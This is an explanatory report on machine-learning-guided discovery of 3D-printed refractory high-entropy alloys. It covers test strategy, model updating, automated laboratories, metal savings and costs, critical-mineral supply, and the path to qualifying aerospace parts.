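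Many teams therefore sort the candidates into groups of similar recipes and take one from each group. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine-Learning-Assisted Compositional Design of Refractory High-Entropy Alloys*, found that four groups suited their candidates, so they made four alloys per round. In their search for oxidation-resistant alloys, Bejjipurapu and colleagues instead picked the alloy with the highest expected improvement, added its predicted result to a copy of the data as if they had measured it, and refitted the model. This reduced the model's uncertainty about similar alloys, so the next pick tended to be a different kind of alloy. After five picks, they deleted the predicted results.

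An agent could build several hundred recipes, and a program could then group them in the same way. A sensible first batch would also include an alloy known to print well, such as TiZrNbTa. If that one cracks too, the powder or the machine is probably at fault. Printing one of the new alloys twice would show how much the results vary between prints.

### Composition, porosity and structure

The finished metal may not match its recipe, because some elements boil away and powders can mix unevenly. Mismatches can also occur in arc melting, which uses an electric arc to melt pieces of metal together on a cooled copper plate. One of Bejjipurapu and colleagues' two best alloys was supposed to contain 30% aluminum and 5% molybdenum, but the sample had 26.2% and 8.3%. The team retrained the predictor on the measured compositions so that the test results were matched to the alloys actually made.

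Laboratories usually measure composition by pointing an electron beam at the sample, which makes each element give off X-rays at characteristic energies. Mulukutla and colleagues measured five points in each of three regions, at about 50 seconds a point, or about 13 minutes per alloy. Differences between the regions show how well the elements have mixed. The method is poor at measuring small amounts of oxygen, so a refractory alloy needs a separate oxygen test.

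Weighing a sample in air and then in water gives its porosity. Suppose a block weighs 9.00 grams in air and 7.98 grams in water. It displaces 1.02 grams of water, so its volume is 1.02 cm³ and its density is 8.82 g/cm³. If the solid alloy should have a density of 9.00 g/cm³, about 2% of the block is empty space. But the expected density depends on the composition. In the niobium-based alloy above, replacing one percentage point of titanium with tungsten raises the density by about 1.6%, which could offset most of the density lost to those pores. The laboratory should therefore measure the composition first.

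Weighing does not show where the pores are, and it can miss thin cracks. To find either, researchers have to polish a slice and examine it under a microscope, or use X-ray tomography, which builds a three-dimensional picture from X-ray images taken at many angles. Tungsten and tantalum absorb X-rays so strongly that tomography works only on very small pieces.

X-ray diffraction identifies an alloy's phases from the angles at which their crystals scatter X-rays. Mulukutla and colleagues ran this check before any mechanical test and found a brittle second phase in eight of their 48 alloys.

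The atom probe, which Rielli has used on other metals, can show where elements collect. It could reveal an oxide layer a few nanometers thick between crystals, like the one Kumar and colleagues found in NbMoTaW. But a run usually takes hours and covers only the tip of a tiny needle, which also takes time to prepare. The atom probe therefore makes the most sense for an alloy that broke much earlier than predicted.

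### Cheap tests before expensive ones

*Emerging Capabilities for the High-Throughput Characterization of Structural Materials* (Miracle, Li and colleagues, 2021) reviews how quickly laboratories can test metals. The table combines some of its figures with times derived from the other teams' procedures. None of the times include sample preparation, which can take longer than the test.

| Test | What it shows | Time per sample |
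|---|---|---|
| Composition at 15 points | Whether the metal matches the recipe | About 13 minutes |
| X-ray diffraction | Which phases formed | Minutes to hours |
| Hardness | A rough indication of strength | A second or less per point |
| Compression at 1,000 °C | Hot yield strength | About 15 minutes |
| Tension on a small sample | Strength and ductility | 8–13 minutes |
| Furnace test in air | Whether the alloy survives oxidation | 24 hours |
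| Creep on a small disk | Slow deformation under load | 200 seconds to 23 days |

Wen and colleagues ran hot compression tests on cylinders 9 mm tall and 6 mm wide. They heated each cylinder at 10 °C per second, held it at the test temperature for five minutes and compressed it. At the slow rate they used, compressing a sample by half takes about eight minutes. They repeated each test two or three times.

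Tension tests do not need much more metal than compression tests. The stretched part of Mulukutla and colleagues' samples was only 8 mm long, 3 mm wide and 1 mm thick. A refractory alloy should have at least one tension test at room temperature, because compression can hide severe brittleness.

Bejjipurapu and colleagues tested oxidation in two stages. They heated thin disks of each alloy in an ordinary furnace at 1,000 °C for 24 hours and dropped any that fell apart or oxidized completely. They then tested each surviving alloy twice in an instrument that weighed it continuously for another 24 hours in hot air. Continuous weighing shows whether oxidation slows as a protective layer forms, which a single weighing at the end cannot. For alloys rich in molybdenum, whose oxide evaporates, the laboratory should also measure how much solid metal is left.

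Creep tests belong near the end. If each takes 100 hours, 20 alloys would occupy one machine for 83 days, while the best three would need less than two weeks. Faster methods exist, but mostly for other metals or very small samples. In the thesis *High-Throughput Characterization of Creep in Additively Manufactured 316L Stainless Steel*, Singh (2026) tested creep up to four times as fast as usual. The US National Academies describe a method in which a laser spins a small sample at up to thousands of revolutions per second, and the rotation stretches it. Researchers have used this method to measure creep at up to 2,300 °C, far hotter than conventional machines can manage.

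A cheap screening test may reject an alloy that would have done well in an expensive one. Hardness at room temperature is a particularly poor guide to strength at 1,200 °C. It is safer to use the early tests only to remove clear failures, such as cracked or badly oxidized samples, and to occasionally send an alloy with middling results on to the creep test to check the screening.

### How a measurement changes the predictions

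With a Gaussian process, the kind of predictor that Bejjipurapu and colleagues used, a new measurement changes the predictions for similar alloys as well as for the one tested. If all the predictions start out equally uncertain, each one changes by

ρσ²/(σ² + β²) × (measured value − predicted value).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the predictions, β is the standard deviation of the measurement, and ρ is the correlation between the prediction errors for two alloys. For the tested alloy itself, ρ is 1.

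In an invented example, the predictor gives alloy A a yield strength of 600 ± 100 MPa at 1,000 °C. The laboratory measures 450 ± 50 MPa. The fraction for A is 100²/(100² + 50²) = 0.8, so its prediction falls by 0.8 × 150 = 120 MPa. The table also shows alloy B, which is similar to A, and alloy C, which is very different.

| Alloy | Correlation with A | Before (MPa) | After (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
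| A, tested | 1 | 600 ± 100 | 480 ± 45 |
| B, similar | 0.88 | 620 ± 100 | 514 ± 62 |
| C, different | 0.01 | 560 ± 100 | 559 ± 100 |

C had the lowest prediction of the three and now has the highest, although nobody has tested it. The prediction for A does not fall all the way to 450 because the predictor treats part of the gap as measurement error.

Real corrections can be much larger. After six batches of four-element alloys, Bejjipurapu and colleagues used their predictor to choose two five-element alloys. It predicted mass gains of 0.93 and 0.79 mg/cm², but the measured gains were 4.76 and 5.87. Both alloys contained 5% vanadium, whose oxide melts at around 680 °C, so the predictor may have underestimated the harm vanadium does. The team then ended the search.

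A reinforcement learning agent needs an extra step after the predictor is updated, because it learned from the old predictions. Suppose the strength score rises from 0 at 300 MPa to 1 at 600 MPa, and the update lowers alloy A's score from 1.00 to 0.60. The agent still values the last step toward A at 1.00. With a learning rate of 0.1, that value falls to 0.96 the next time the agent completes the recipe, and to about 0.74 after ten completions. A deep Q-network also trains on stored transitions with rewards from the old predictor, so the program has to rescore or delete them. The simplest solution is to train a new agent after every round, which takes only computer time.

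### Failed prints and porous samples

When a print falls apart, researchers can't measure its strength, but they can record which recipe failed at which laser settings and train a separate model on those failures. Mulukutla and colleagues trained one to estimate the probability that an alloy would form the single phase they wanted, then multiplied each risky candidate's expected benefit by that probability.

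Suppose one alloy has an expected improvement of 40 MPa but only a 30% chance of printing without cracks, while another has an expected improvement of 20 MPa and a 90% chance. Multiplying the improvement by the probability gives 12 MPa for the first and 18 MPa for the second, so the laboratory should print the second. A programmer could multiply an agent's reward by the same probability. Recording a failed print as an alloy with zero strength would be a mistake, because the strength predictor would then also underestimate similar alloys that print well.

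Failures can take up a large part of a campaign. Of Mulukutla and colleagues' 48 alloys, seven failed during processing and eight contained the brittle phase, so only 33 provided data for the property models. In the last batch of 16, nine were unusable. The failures were partly a result of searching close to the limit of stability, where the strongest alloys were. The paper is unclear about whether the probability model was also trained on the seven processing failures. According to one passage it was, but according to another the model covered only phases.

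A porous sample is more likely to mislead the model than a failed one because its measured strength looks normal. Suppose an alloy with 5% tungsten prints well and has a strength of 450 MPa. One with 15% tungsten would reach 520 MPa if it were solid, but the laser didn't melt all of the powder, so the porous sample reaches only 400 MPa. A predictor trained only on compositions and measured strengths will estimate that each percentage point of tungsten lowers strength by 5 MPa, when it actually raises it by 7. The agent will then avoid tungsten, and the laboratory may never print the samples that would correct the error.

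Mulukutla and colleagues had a similar problem with cast and rolled metal. Several of their alloys had low ductility or gave inconsistent results. The team traced this to uneven crystals left by the heat treatment, not to the composition, and warns that such results can send the search in the wrong direction.

The predictor can take porosity as an input, or the laboratory can leave out samples below a threshold, for example 99% of full density. UNSW could also arc-melt a small piece of each alloy for comparison. If the cast piece is strong and the printed one is weak, printing probably caused the weakness. The comparison isn't perfect, since printing also changes the crystals, but the extra work would be a much smaller loss than giving up on a good family of alloys.

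### Two campaigns with refractory alloys

At least two teams have completed closed loops that aimed for strong refractory high-entropy alloys at 1,000 °C. Neither used reinforcement learning.

Wen and colleagues wanted alloys that were strong at 1,000 °C and ductile at room temperature. They had about 2 billion candidates made from ten elements, but only 54 published measurements of strength at 1,000 °C and 145 of room-temperature ductility, all from arc-melted alloys. A genetic algorithm searched for compositions with a high expected improvement in both properties. The team cast 24 alloys in six rounds by arc melting and tested them all in compression.

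Four of the 24 alloys stood out, with yield strengths of 714 to 1,061 MPa at 1,000 °C and fracture strains of 17.2% to 50% at room temperature. The table compares two of them with an alloy from the first round and two well-known older alloys.

| Alloy | Round | Yield strength at 1,000 °C (MPa) | Fracture strain at room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiZrHfNbTa | Older alloy | 295 | Above 50% |
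| NbMoTaW | Older alloy | 548 | 2.6% |
| Zr10Nb21Ti18Hf21Ta20Mo10 | 1 | 550 | Above 50% |
| Zr24Nb29Mo9Hf20Ta18 | 6 | 714 | 50% or more |
| Zr13Nb27Mo26Hf13Ta21 | 6 | 1,061 | 17.2% |

The strongest alloy still had a yield strength of about 940 MPa at 1,200 °C, which Wen and colleagues say is higher than any reported for a refractory high-entropy alloy. This is an impressive result from so few experiments. But the alloy's density is about 11 g/cm³ by the usual mixing rule, above Gao and colleagues' limit of 9 g/cm³ for turbine blades. Its fracture strain of 17.2% was measured in compression and doesn't guarantee any ductility in tension. Wen and colleagues did not optimize for oxidation or creep resistance, and they name both as future work.

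A team at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an reported the other campaign in *Closed-loop inverse design of high entropy alloys using symbolic regression-oriented optimization* (2025). They used symbolic regression, which looks for a short formula that fits the data, to link yield strength at 1,000 °C to the heat needed to melt the metal. This led them to alloys of vanadium, titanium, molybdenum, niobium and zirconium. They made 21 alloys in four rounds, and 12 had a better yield strength for their density. Two exceeded 110 MPa per g/cm³, compared with about 97 at 1,000 °C for Wen and colleagues' strongest alloy, so the lighter metals seem to have been a good choice.

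The Xi'an team does not specify in its abstract whether it cast or printed its samples, and Wen and colleagues cast theirs. The two campaigns are therefore good evidence that a closed loop can improve refractory alloys using about 20 samples, but not that it can do so when every sample also has to survive printing.

### What a first batch could show

Zhuang and Rielli have not said how many alloys they will print first. If they print only a handful, the earlier campaigns suggest that the best alloys will come later. Wen and colleagues' four best alloys all came from the fifth and sixth rounds. The first five rounds showed that alloys of zirconium, niobium, molybdenum, hafnium and tantalum often did well, so the team searched only that family in the sixth. Bejjipurapu and colleagues' first batch oxidized badly. *Two-Shot Optimization of Compositionally Complex Refractory Alloys* (2024) scored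 alloys on a combined measure of hardness and stiffness relative to density, and the best alloy of the second round scored 54% higher than the best of the first.

A first batch can still contain a good alloy. One of Wen and colleagues' first four alloys was nearly twice as strong as TiZrHfNbTa at 1,000 °C and could be compressed by more than 50% without breaking. A printed alloy with similar results in tension would be a success for the ASU and UNSW team.

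The first batch would be more useful as a test of the predictors. Suppose the team prints eight alloys and the predictor gives a standard deviation for each. If those standard deviations are accurate and the errors are independent, about five of the eight measurements should fall within one standard deviation of the prediction. The chance of two or fewer doing so would be less than 2%, so that result would strongly suggest that the standard deviations are too small. The team should publish the predictions and measurements, including those for failed prints, so that others can check this.

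Testing eight alloys would reveal less about printability. Even if 30% of the agent's proposals crack, there is about a 6% chance that all eight would print without cracking. The team also could not show from one batch that reinforcement learning had helped unless it printed alloys chosen by another method for comparison.

### Automated laboratories

More samples would answer these questions faster, and several universities are building machines to make them. A University of Toronto team used a partly automated laboratory to find six promising alloys of nickel, cobalt and chromium in a few weeks, according to U of T Engineering. At temperatures up to 1,000 °C, one of them resisted oxidation 85% better than Inconel 625, a common nickel alloy. These are not refractory alloys, and three elements give fairly few combinations to search. The team wants to work with ten or twelve elements and test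 at 1,200 °C.

Texas A&M University announced a much larger project in 2026, with $24.9 million from the US National Science Foundation over six years. Texas A&M Engineering's *Texas A&M to build first national self-driving laboratory for metals* describes robots that will melt, shape, heat-treat and test alloys around the clock while a program chooses what to make next. The target is 50 alloys a month in the first year and more than 200 a month by the sixth. Students and researchers in the group behind the project made more than 1,150 alloys by hand in four years, or about 24 a month. The first-year target is only about double that rate, which makes it fairly believable.

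The laboratory will vary both the composition of each metal and how it processes it, so its data should help separate the two effects. It also plans to release the results of failed experiments, which researchers rarely publish. Access will be free for US academics, so ASU could apply, but the announcement doesn't mention 3D printing.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison's AlloyBot is more relevant to refractory alloys because it is meant to start with tungsten alloys for fusion reactors. *Bringing the AlloyBot Self-Driving Laboratory to Life* sets a target of testing alloys more than 100 times faster than today. The complete loop is still a plan, and the university has given the team seed funding to connect the robots, instruments and planning software.

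Sample-making is further along. The Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation's *Arc Melting Apparatus and Approach* describes a design in which a robot arm loads the metals and four electrodes melt them in parallel. The preprint *AlloyBot* (Selvaraj, Boonpetch and colleagues, 2026) presents the system, and Kube Lab's *Auto-Synthesis* gives its speed as more than 100 compositions a week. At that rate, testing becomes the bottleneck. A 100-hour creep test on each of 100 alloys a week would keep about 60 machines running nonstop.

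AlloyBot casts its samples, but another group at Wisconsin has developed a machine that prints samples instead. The Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation's *Weighing Apparatus, Autonomous Material Synthesis System and Methods Therefor* describes a powder bed system that mixes metal powders in different ratios and prints many compositions without an operator. A machine like this would suit Zhuang and Rielli's plan well if it can handle refractory powders.

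## From a test sample to an aircraft part

An alloy that does well in the laboratory still has to become a part that somebody can afford, inspect and approve. Zhuang and Rielli expect printing to save most of the metal that machining wastes. They also expect a faster search for alloys to bring new engines and hypersonic vehicles into service sooner. Printing does save metal for some shapes, but the time savings are more doubtful because much of the work comes after the composition is chosen.

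### How much metal printing saves

Zhuang and Rielli write that machining wastes up to 95% of refractory metal, while printing can bring the waste close to zero. At 95% waste, a 1 kg part is cut from a 20 kg block. Zhuang and Rielli cite no source, but Mireles, Rodriguez and colleagues (2020), in *Additive Manufacture of Refractory Alloy C103 for Propulsion Applications*, give almost the same figure for thrusters made of C103, the niobium alloy with hafnium and titanium. Machining these hollow, thin-walled parts from solid bar removes 95–98% of the metal. The 95% figure is therefore realistic for a rocket nozzle but much too high for a compact bracket.

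By the same paper's estimate, printing wastes only 5–10% of the part's mass, as oversized powder, supports and surfaces that need machining, so a 1 kg part takes about 1.1 kg of powder. Powder costs about a third more than bar, so the metal for the printed part costs as much as 1.5 kg of bar, while the machined part takes 20 kg. Two of the four authors worked for companies that make or print C103, which gave them an interest in a favorable comparison. But even if printing wasted as much metal as the part contains, the powder would cost no more than 2.7 kg of bar.

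The estimate leaves out losses at the powder maker. Laser powder bed fusion needs grains between 15 and 45 micrometers across, and atomizing metal produces many that are larger or smaller. If half the metal came out in the right range, the maker would have to melt 2.2 kg to supply 1.1 kg. Some of the rest may suit directed energy deposition, which uses grains of 63 to 150 micrometers, and the maker can remelt some of what remains.

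Spoiled powder could be a bigger loss. Filling a print bed 250 mm square to a depth of 100 mm takes about 30 kg of C103 powder, even if the finished parts weigh only 1 kg. Operators sieve and reuse the other 29 kg, but it picks up oxygen. If the powder lasts for ten builds, each build uses up a tenth of the leftover powder, or 2.9 kg for every kilogram of parts. That is far from zero waste, but much less than 19 kg. Printing more parts at once would reduce the loss.

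Mireles and colleagues did not measure how many times C103 powder can be reused, but recommend doing so. SERDP-ESTCP, a pair of US defense research programs, has a project to measure how the powder takes up oxygen and to remove the oxygen-rich layer. Purdue University's *Refractory Alloys for AM Powder Recycling* offers a plasma treatment for the same purpose, which suggests that spoiled powder is expensive enough to be worth treating.

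Machining chips have some value too. Machinery Market describes a US program to turn military scrap, including machining waste, into printing powder. Aviation maintenance depots alone discard more than 60,000 pounds (27 metric tons) of mixed metal a week. So "waste" in the 95% figure means metal that doesn't end up in the part, and some of it can be recycled into powder.

### Why the powder is expensive

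Powder makers usually melt a metal in a ceramic container and break up the falling stream with jets of gas. Refractory metals melt at such high temperatures that this rarely works. *Additive Manufacture of Refractory Metals for Aerospace Applications* (Mireles, 2021) describes three alternatives. An electric coil can melt the tip of a bar without a container, and gas jets then break up the drops. A plasma torch can melt and break up the end of a wire. Plasma can also melt rough, angular grains of powder, which become round as they fall and solidify.

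The bar and wire methods need solid metal of the exact composition, and a brittle alloy may be impossible to draw into wire. In 2021, printer-ready powder was available for pure tungsten, molybdenum, tantalum and niobium, but for only a few refractory alloys, mainly C103 and mixtures of tantalum and tungsten. Almost anything an agent proposes would therefore be a special order. Minimum orders for conventional bar start at about 45 kg, according to Mireles and colleagues. If powder makers set a similar minimum, a laboratory would have to buy about 360 kg to test eight alloys.

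Blending elemental powders, as Mooraj and colleagues did for TiZrNbTa, is the sensible choice for early rounds of testing. A factory making flight parts would probably prefer ready-made alloy powder, because a blend can separate or melt unevenly. Switching to alloy powder means checking the printer settings again.

### Where the metals come from

China mined about 67,000 of the world's 85,000 metric tons of tungsten in 2025, according to Saloum (2026), in *Tungsten*, a US Geological Survey summary. Nobody has mined tungsten commercially in the United States since 2015. China introduced export controls on some tungsten products in February 2025, and prices in Rotterdam roughly doubled that year, then kept climbing. The International Energy Agency (IEA) describes a sixfold rise between January 2025 and April 2026. Egan (2026), in *IEA*, a news summary of the agency's report, gives the increase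 as 620%, which would be slightly more than sevenfold.

Supplies have tightened further since then. Shanghai Metals Market estimated in *China's Shifting Tungsten Trade Landscape* (2026) that China's tungsten exports in August 2026 were 31.7% lower than a year earlier. The United States has moved to keep its tungsten scrap at home (Hsiao, *US locks down tungsten and battery scrap exports*, 2026). From January 1, 2027, new US defense contracts will also restrict tungsten powder and heavy alloys connected to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with some exceptions (EconoTimes, *U.S. Defense Procurement Rules Add Pressure to Tungsten Supply Ahead of 2027*, 2026). Firms that want to print tungsten parts for the US military will have to compete for tungsten produced elsewhere.

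About half of the world's tantalum comes from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the United States imports all the newly mined tantalum it uses, according to Friedline (2026), in *Tantalum*. China supplied 47% of US imports of tantalum metal and powder from 2021 to 2024, so buying ore from outside Congo would not be enough to secure the US supply. The Rubaya mines in eastern Congo produce around 15% of the world's coltan, the main tantalum ore. M23, an armed group backed by Rwanda, has occupied them since April 2024, according to a press release by the campaign group Global Witness on allAfrica (2026). Tantalum prices rose by 158% in the first half of 2026. Yicai Global's *AI Demand, African Supply Disruptions Send Tantalum Prices Higher* (2026) attributes the rise to disrupted mines and demand for AI servers, whose electronics contain tantalum.

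Niobium looks safer, although its supply is even more concentrated. Brazil produces about 93% and Canada 5%, as Friedline (2026) reports in *Niobium (Columbium)*. The average value of ferroniobium, the form steelmakers buy, stayed at $26 a kilogram in 2024 and 2025. A company is trying to finance a mine in Nebraska, which would be the only one in the United States. But the OECD lists niobium, along with tantalum, among the materials on which export restrictions grew most in 2024.

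These changes affect the agent's choices because cost is one of its five criteria. A predictor that still used prices from January 2025 would have underestimated tungsten's price in April 2026 by more than 80% and tantalum's by about two-thirds. Updating the prices is easy, but the agent then has to train again, and the best composition may change. A designer could also cap the shares of tungsten and tantalum. The search would move toward niobium and molybdenum, which would make the alloys lighter but could increase dependence on Brazil.

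Finished powder can also be hard to move across borders. 6K Additive's *C103 Niobium Powder* carries a notice that the company's products are subject to US export controls. A project that designs alloys in Arizona and prints them in Sydney may need a license or an exemption to ship some powders.

### Why a large part can fail when a sample succeeds

*A critical review on additive manufacturing of refractory alloys* notes that most research on these alloys is still at laboratory scale. A small sample loses heat quickly to the metal plate beneath it. The time heat takes to spread through a metal is roughly

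time = L²/D,

where L is the distance and D the thermal diffusivity, which is about 23 mm²/s for niobium. Heat takes about one second to travel 5 mm and about seven minutes to travel 100 mm. If the printer adds a layer every 30 seconds, a tall part gets hotter as it grows. The upper layers then cool more slowly, which usually gives them larger crystals and a different strength from the layers near the plate. Thin walls also cool differently from thick sections because loose powder conducts heat poorly.

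The extra heat can help with tungsten or molybdenum, which are less brittle when warm, but the part still has to cool to room temperature. Larger parts are more likely to crack as they cool. The edges of a narrow sample can shrink a little and relieve the stress, while the middle of a wide part can't. A thicker stressed region also releases more energy when it cracks, so a large part can split at a stress that wouldn't crack a small one.

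Larger parts also contain more flaws. The niobium alloy wall that Guo and colleagues printed had a volume of about 1.9 cm³, and a 1 kg part of the same alloy would have a volume of about 94 cm³. Suppose the process leaves an average of one dangerous pore per 100 cm³, scattered at random. The wall would have about a 2% chance of containing at least one, and the part about 61%. A laboratory could therefore test several samples with no dangerous pores and still be unable to make a reliable part.

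For a brittle material, engineers often estimate the effect of size with Weibull's formula:

strength of part / strength of sample = (V_sample / V_part)^(1/m).

V is the volume under stress, and m is higher when samples break at more consistent stresses. The 1 kg part would have 68% of the wall's strength if m is 10 and 91% if m is 40. A ductile alloy loses less strength because it can deform around a small flaw, which is another reason to include ductility in an agent's reward.

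Printed tungsten shows how serious hidden flaws can be. In Mireles' tests at NASA, printed samples had at most about half the tensile strength of conventional tungsten because of tiny cracks throughout the metal. The cracks also let gas leak at low pressure through all the samples with walls 0.5 to 1 mm thick, and hot isostatic pressing didn't help. A rocket chamber made this way would need a sealing layer or a better alloy.

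Inspectors have few ways to find such flaws without cutting the part open. X-ray tomography of tungsten or tantalum works only on very small pieces, and images of whole parts are unreadable. Neutrons penetrate further, but few companies offer neutron scans, and the scans can leave the part radioactive. Ultrasound works poorly on rough printed surfaces unless someone smooths them first.

### From a composition to an approved part

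Once a team has chosen an alloy, it has to keep the composition fixed. Engineers collect strength data for one composition made in one way, and they have to repeat some of the tests if the composition changes, or sometimes if only the powder supplier does. If a closed loop kept changing the alloy to improve it, they would have to keep repeating tests.

The team first has to make the powder consistent from batch to batch. ADDMAN (2026), a manufacturer of printed parts, has a nine-page specification for C103 powder alone. The team also has to standardize the printer settings and the heat treatment. Mireles and colleagues heated their printed C103 to 1,100 °C in a vacuum, wrapped in tantalum foil to absorb stray oxygen. The foil came out brittle because it had absorbed oxygen and carbon that could otherwise have reached the parts. Anyone hoping to print replacement parts near a battlefield would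 need a similar vacuum furnace as well as a printer.

Next comes the statistical testing. Designers don't use an alloy's average strength. For a critical part, they may want a value that 99% of the material will exceed, with 95% confidence. If they assume nothing about how the results are spread, they can use the weakest of n samples, provided that

0.99ⁿ < 0.05.

Finding a strength that 99% of the material will exceed, with 95% confidence and no assumption about how strength is distributed, takes 299 samples. Finding one that 90% will exceed takes only 29, but designers need separate values for different temperatures and printing directions. Five temperatures and two directions would require 290 samples.

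When an alloy's strength varies widely between samples, a designer can sometimes rely on only a small part of its average strength. After heat treatment and hot isostatic pressing, Mireles and colleagues' C103 had an average yield strength of 326 MPa with a standard deviation of 106 MPa (the paper's table appears to have the headings for yield and ultimate strength swapped). If results followed a bell curve with that spread, about 1% of samples would yield below 80 MPa. The team attributes the scatter to the small number of samples and possible differences between builds. The metal might prove much more consistent, but showing that would require more testing.

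Fatigue and creep tests take longer. Ten million load cycles at 50 per second take 2.3 days per sample, and a creep test of 10,000 hours takes almost 14 months. More machines let a laboratory run more tests at once, but they don't shorten the longest one. *A critical review on additive manufacturing of refractory alloys* lists fatigue and creep among the data the field still lacks.

Parts exposed to hot oxygen usually also need a coating. NASA's candidates include a mixture of silicon, iron and chromium called R512E, but researchers still have to find out how well such coatings stick to rough printed surfaces. The manufacturer must wait for those results before testing a complete part in an engine and asking the customer or an aviation regulator to approve it.

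| Step | Time or effort | Effect of a faster composition search |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a composition | Hours to years | Large |
| Find printer settings | 63 trials for one alloy in Jiang and colleagues' study | Some, if the program predicts printability well |
| Measure strength statistics | 29 to 299 samples per condition | None |
| Test fatigue | 2.3 days per sample for 10 million cycles | None |
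| Test creep | Almost 14 months for 10,000 hours | None |
| Coat, inspect and approve the part | Depends on the part | Little or none |

C103, a niobium alloy, gives an idea of the total time. Its maker had powder and preliminary printed results by 2015, when it gave the conference talk *Development of the Additive Manufacturing Process for the ATI C-103™ Niobium Alloy*. ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Additive Manufacturing*, which covers printed C103 parts for spaceflight, came eight years later, in 2023, even though the alloy had been in use since the Apollo program and needed no composition search. Some companies did not wait for the standard, and small satellite thrusters face easier approval than aircraft engines. A Payload article sponsored by the manufacturer lists printed C103 in spacecraft thrusters and in combustion chambers for a Moon lander.

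Suppose a new alloy takes three years to find and eight more to bring into use. A search ten times as fast would cut the total from 11 years to 8.3, or by about a quarter. That saving is useful but much smaller than the "decades" in Zhuang and Rielli's article might suggest. The program could save more time by rejecting alloys that would crack when made into a large part or fail a creep test years later. To do that, it would need good predictors of those failures, which hardly exist yet.

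A quick search helps only if it looks for alloys a manufacturer could use. USC Viterbi's *No Time for Trial and Error* describes a tungsten alloy, W42Re30Os28, that researchers found in an afternoon with a new 3D-printing technique. It keeps its strength up to 1,400 °C, but it is 30% rhenium by weight. At the $3,500 a kilogram that Mireles gives, the rhenium alone would cost about $1,050 per kilogram of alloy. The alloy also contains osmium, one of the rarest metals, and by the usual mixing rule it is denser than pure tungsten.

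Printing can also save time after approval. NASA's *Rapid Analysis and Manufacturing Propulsion Technology (RAMPT)* describes how directed energy deposition cut the production time of a rocket nozzle from years to months or weeks. This saving comes from the printing, regardless of how the alloy was chosen.

### What the US Army is paying for

The University of Arizona received two Army grants in 2025 for work on hypersonic vehicles. The first, in March, was $3.1 million for refractory alloys. The second, in August, was $5 million, according to the University of Arizona's *College of Engineering team wins $5M to speed defense manufacturing* (2025). It pays for 3D printing and machine learning, but the team and its partner Raytheon will build the prototypes from nickel alloys. Sammy Tin, who leads the team, says that a leading edge or rocket nozzle has to survive long periods of high stress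 at temperatures above 1,100 °C, which is about the limit for nickel alloys.

The nickel project may still help with refractory parts. The team plans to use sound waves to detect defects while a part is printing, and to train a program on simple shapes to interpret the signals. If the method works on refractory metals, it could avoid some of the problems with X-rays, and operators could correct a bad build before wasting more powder.

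The Army is also funding a search for refractory high-entropy alloys that stretch at room temperature. UC Davis' *Our New Research will be Funded by the Army Research Office* describes a plan to combine calculations with rapid experiments, much as Zhuang and Rielli intend to. But this project seeks alloys that factories can machine and shape by conventional means, so the Army is not relying on 3D printing alone to make refractory alloys usable.
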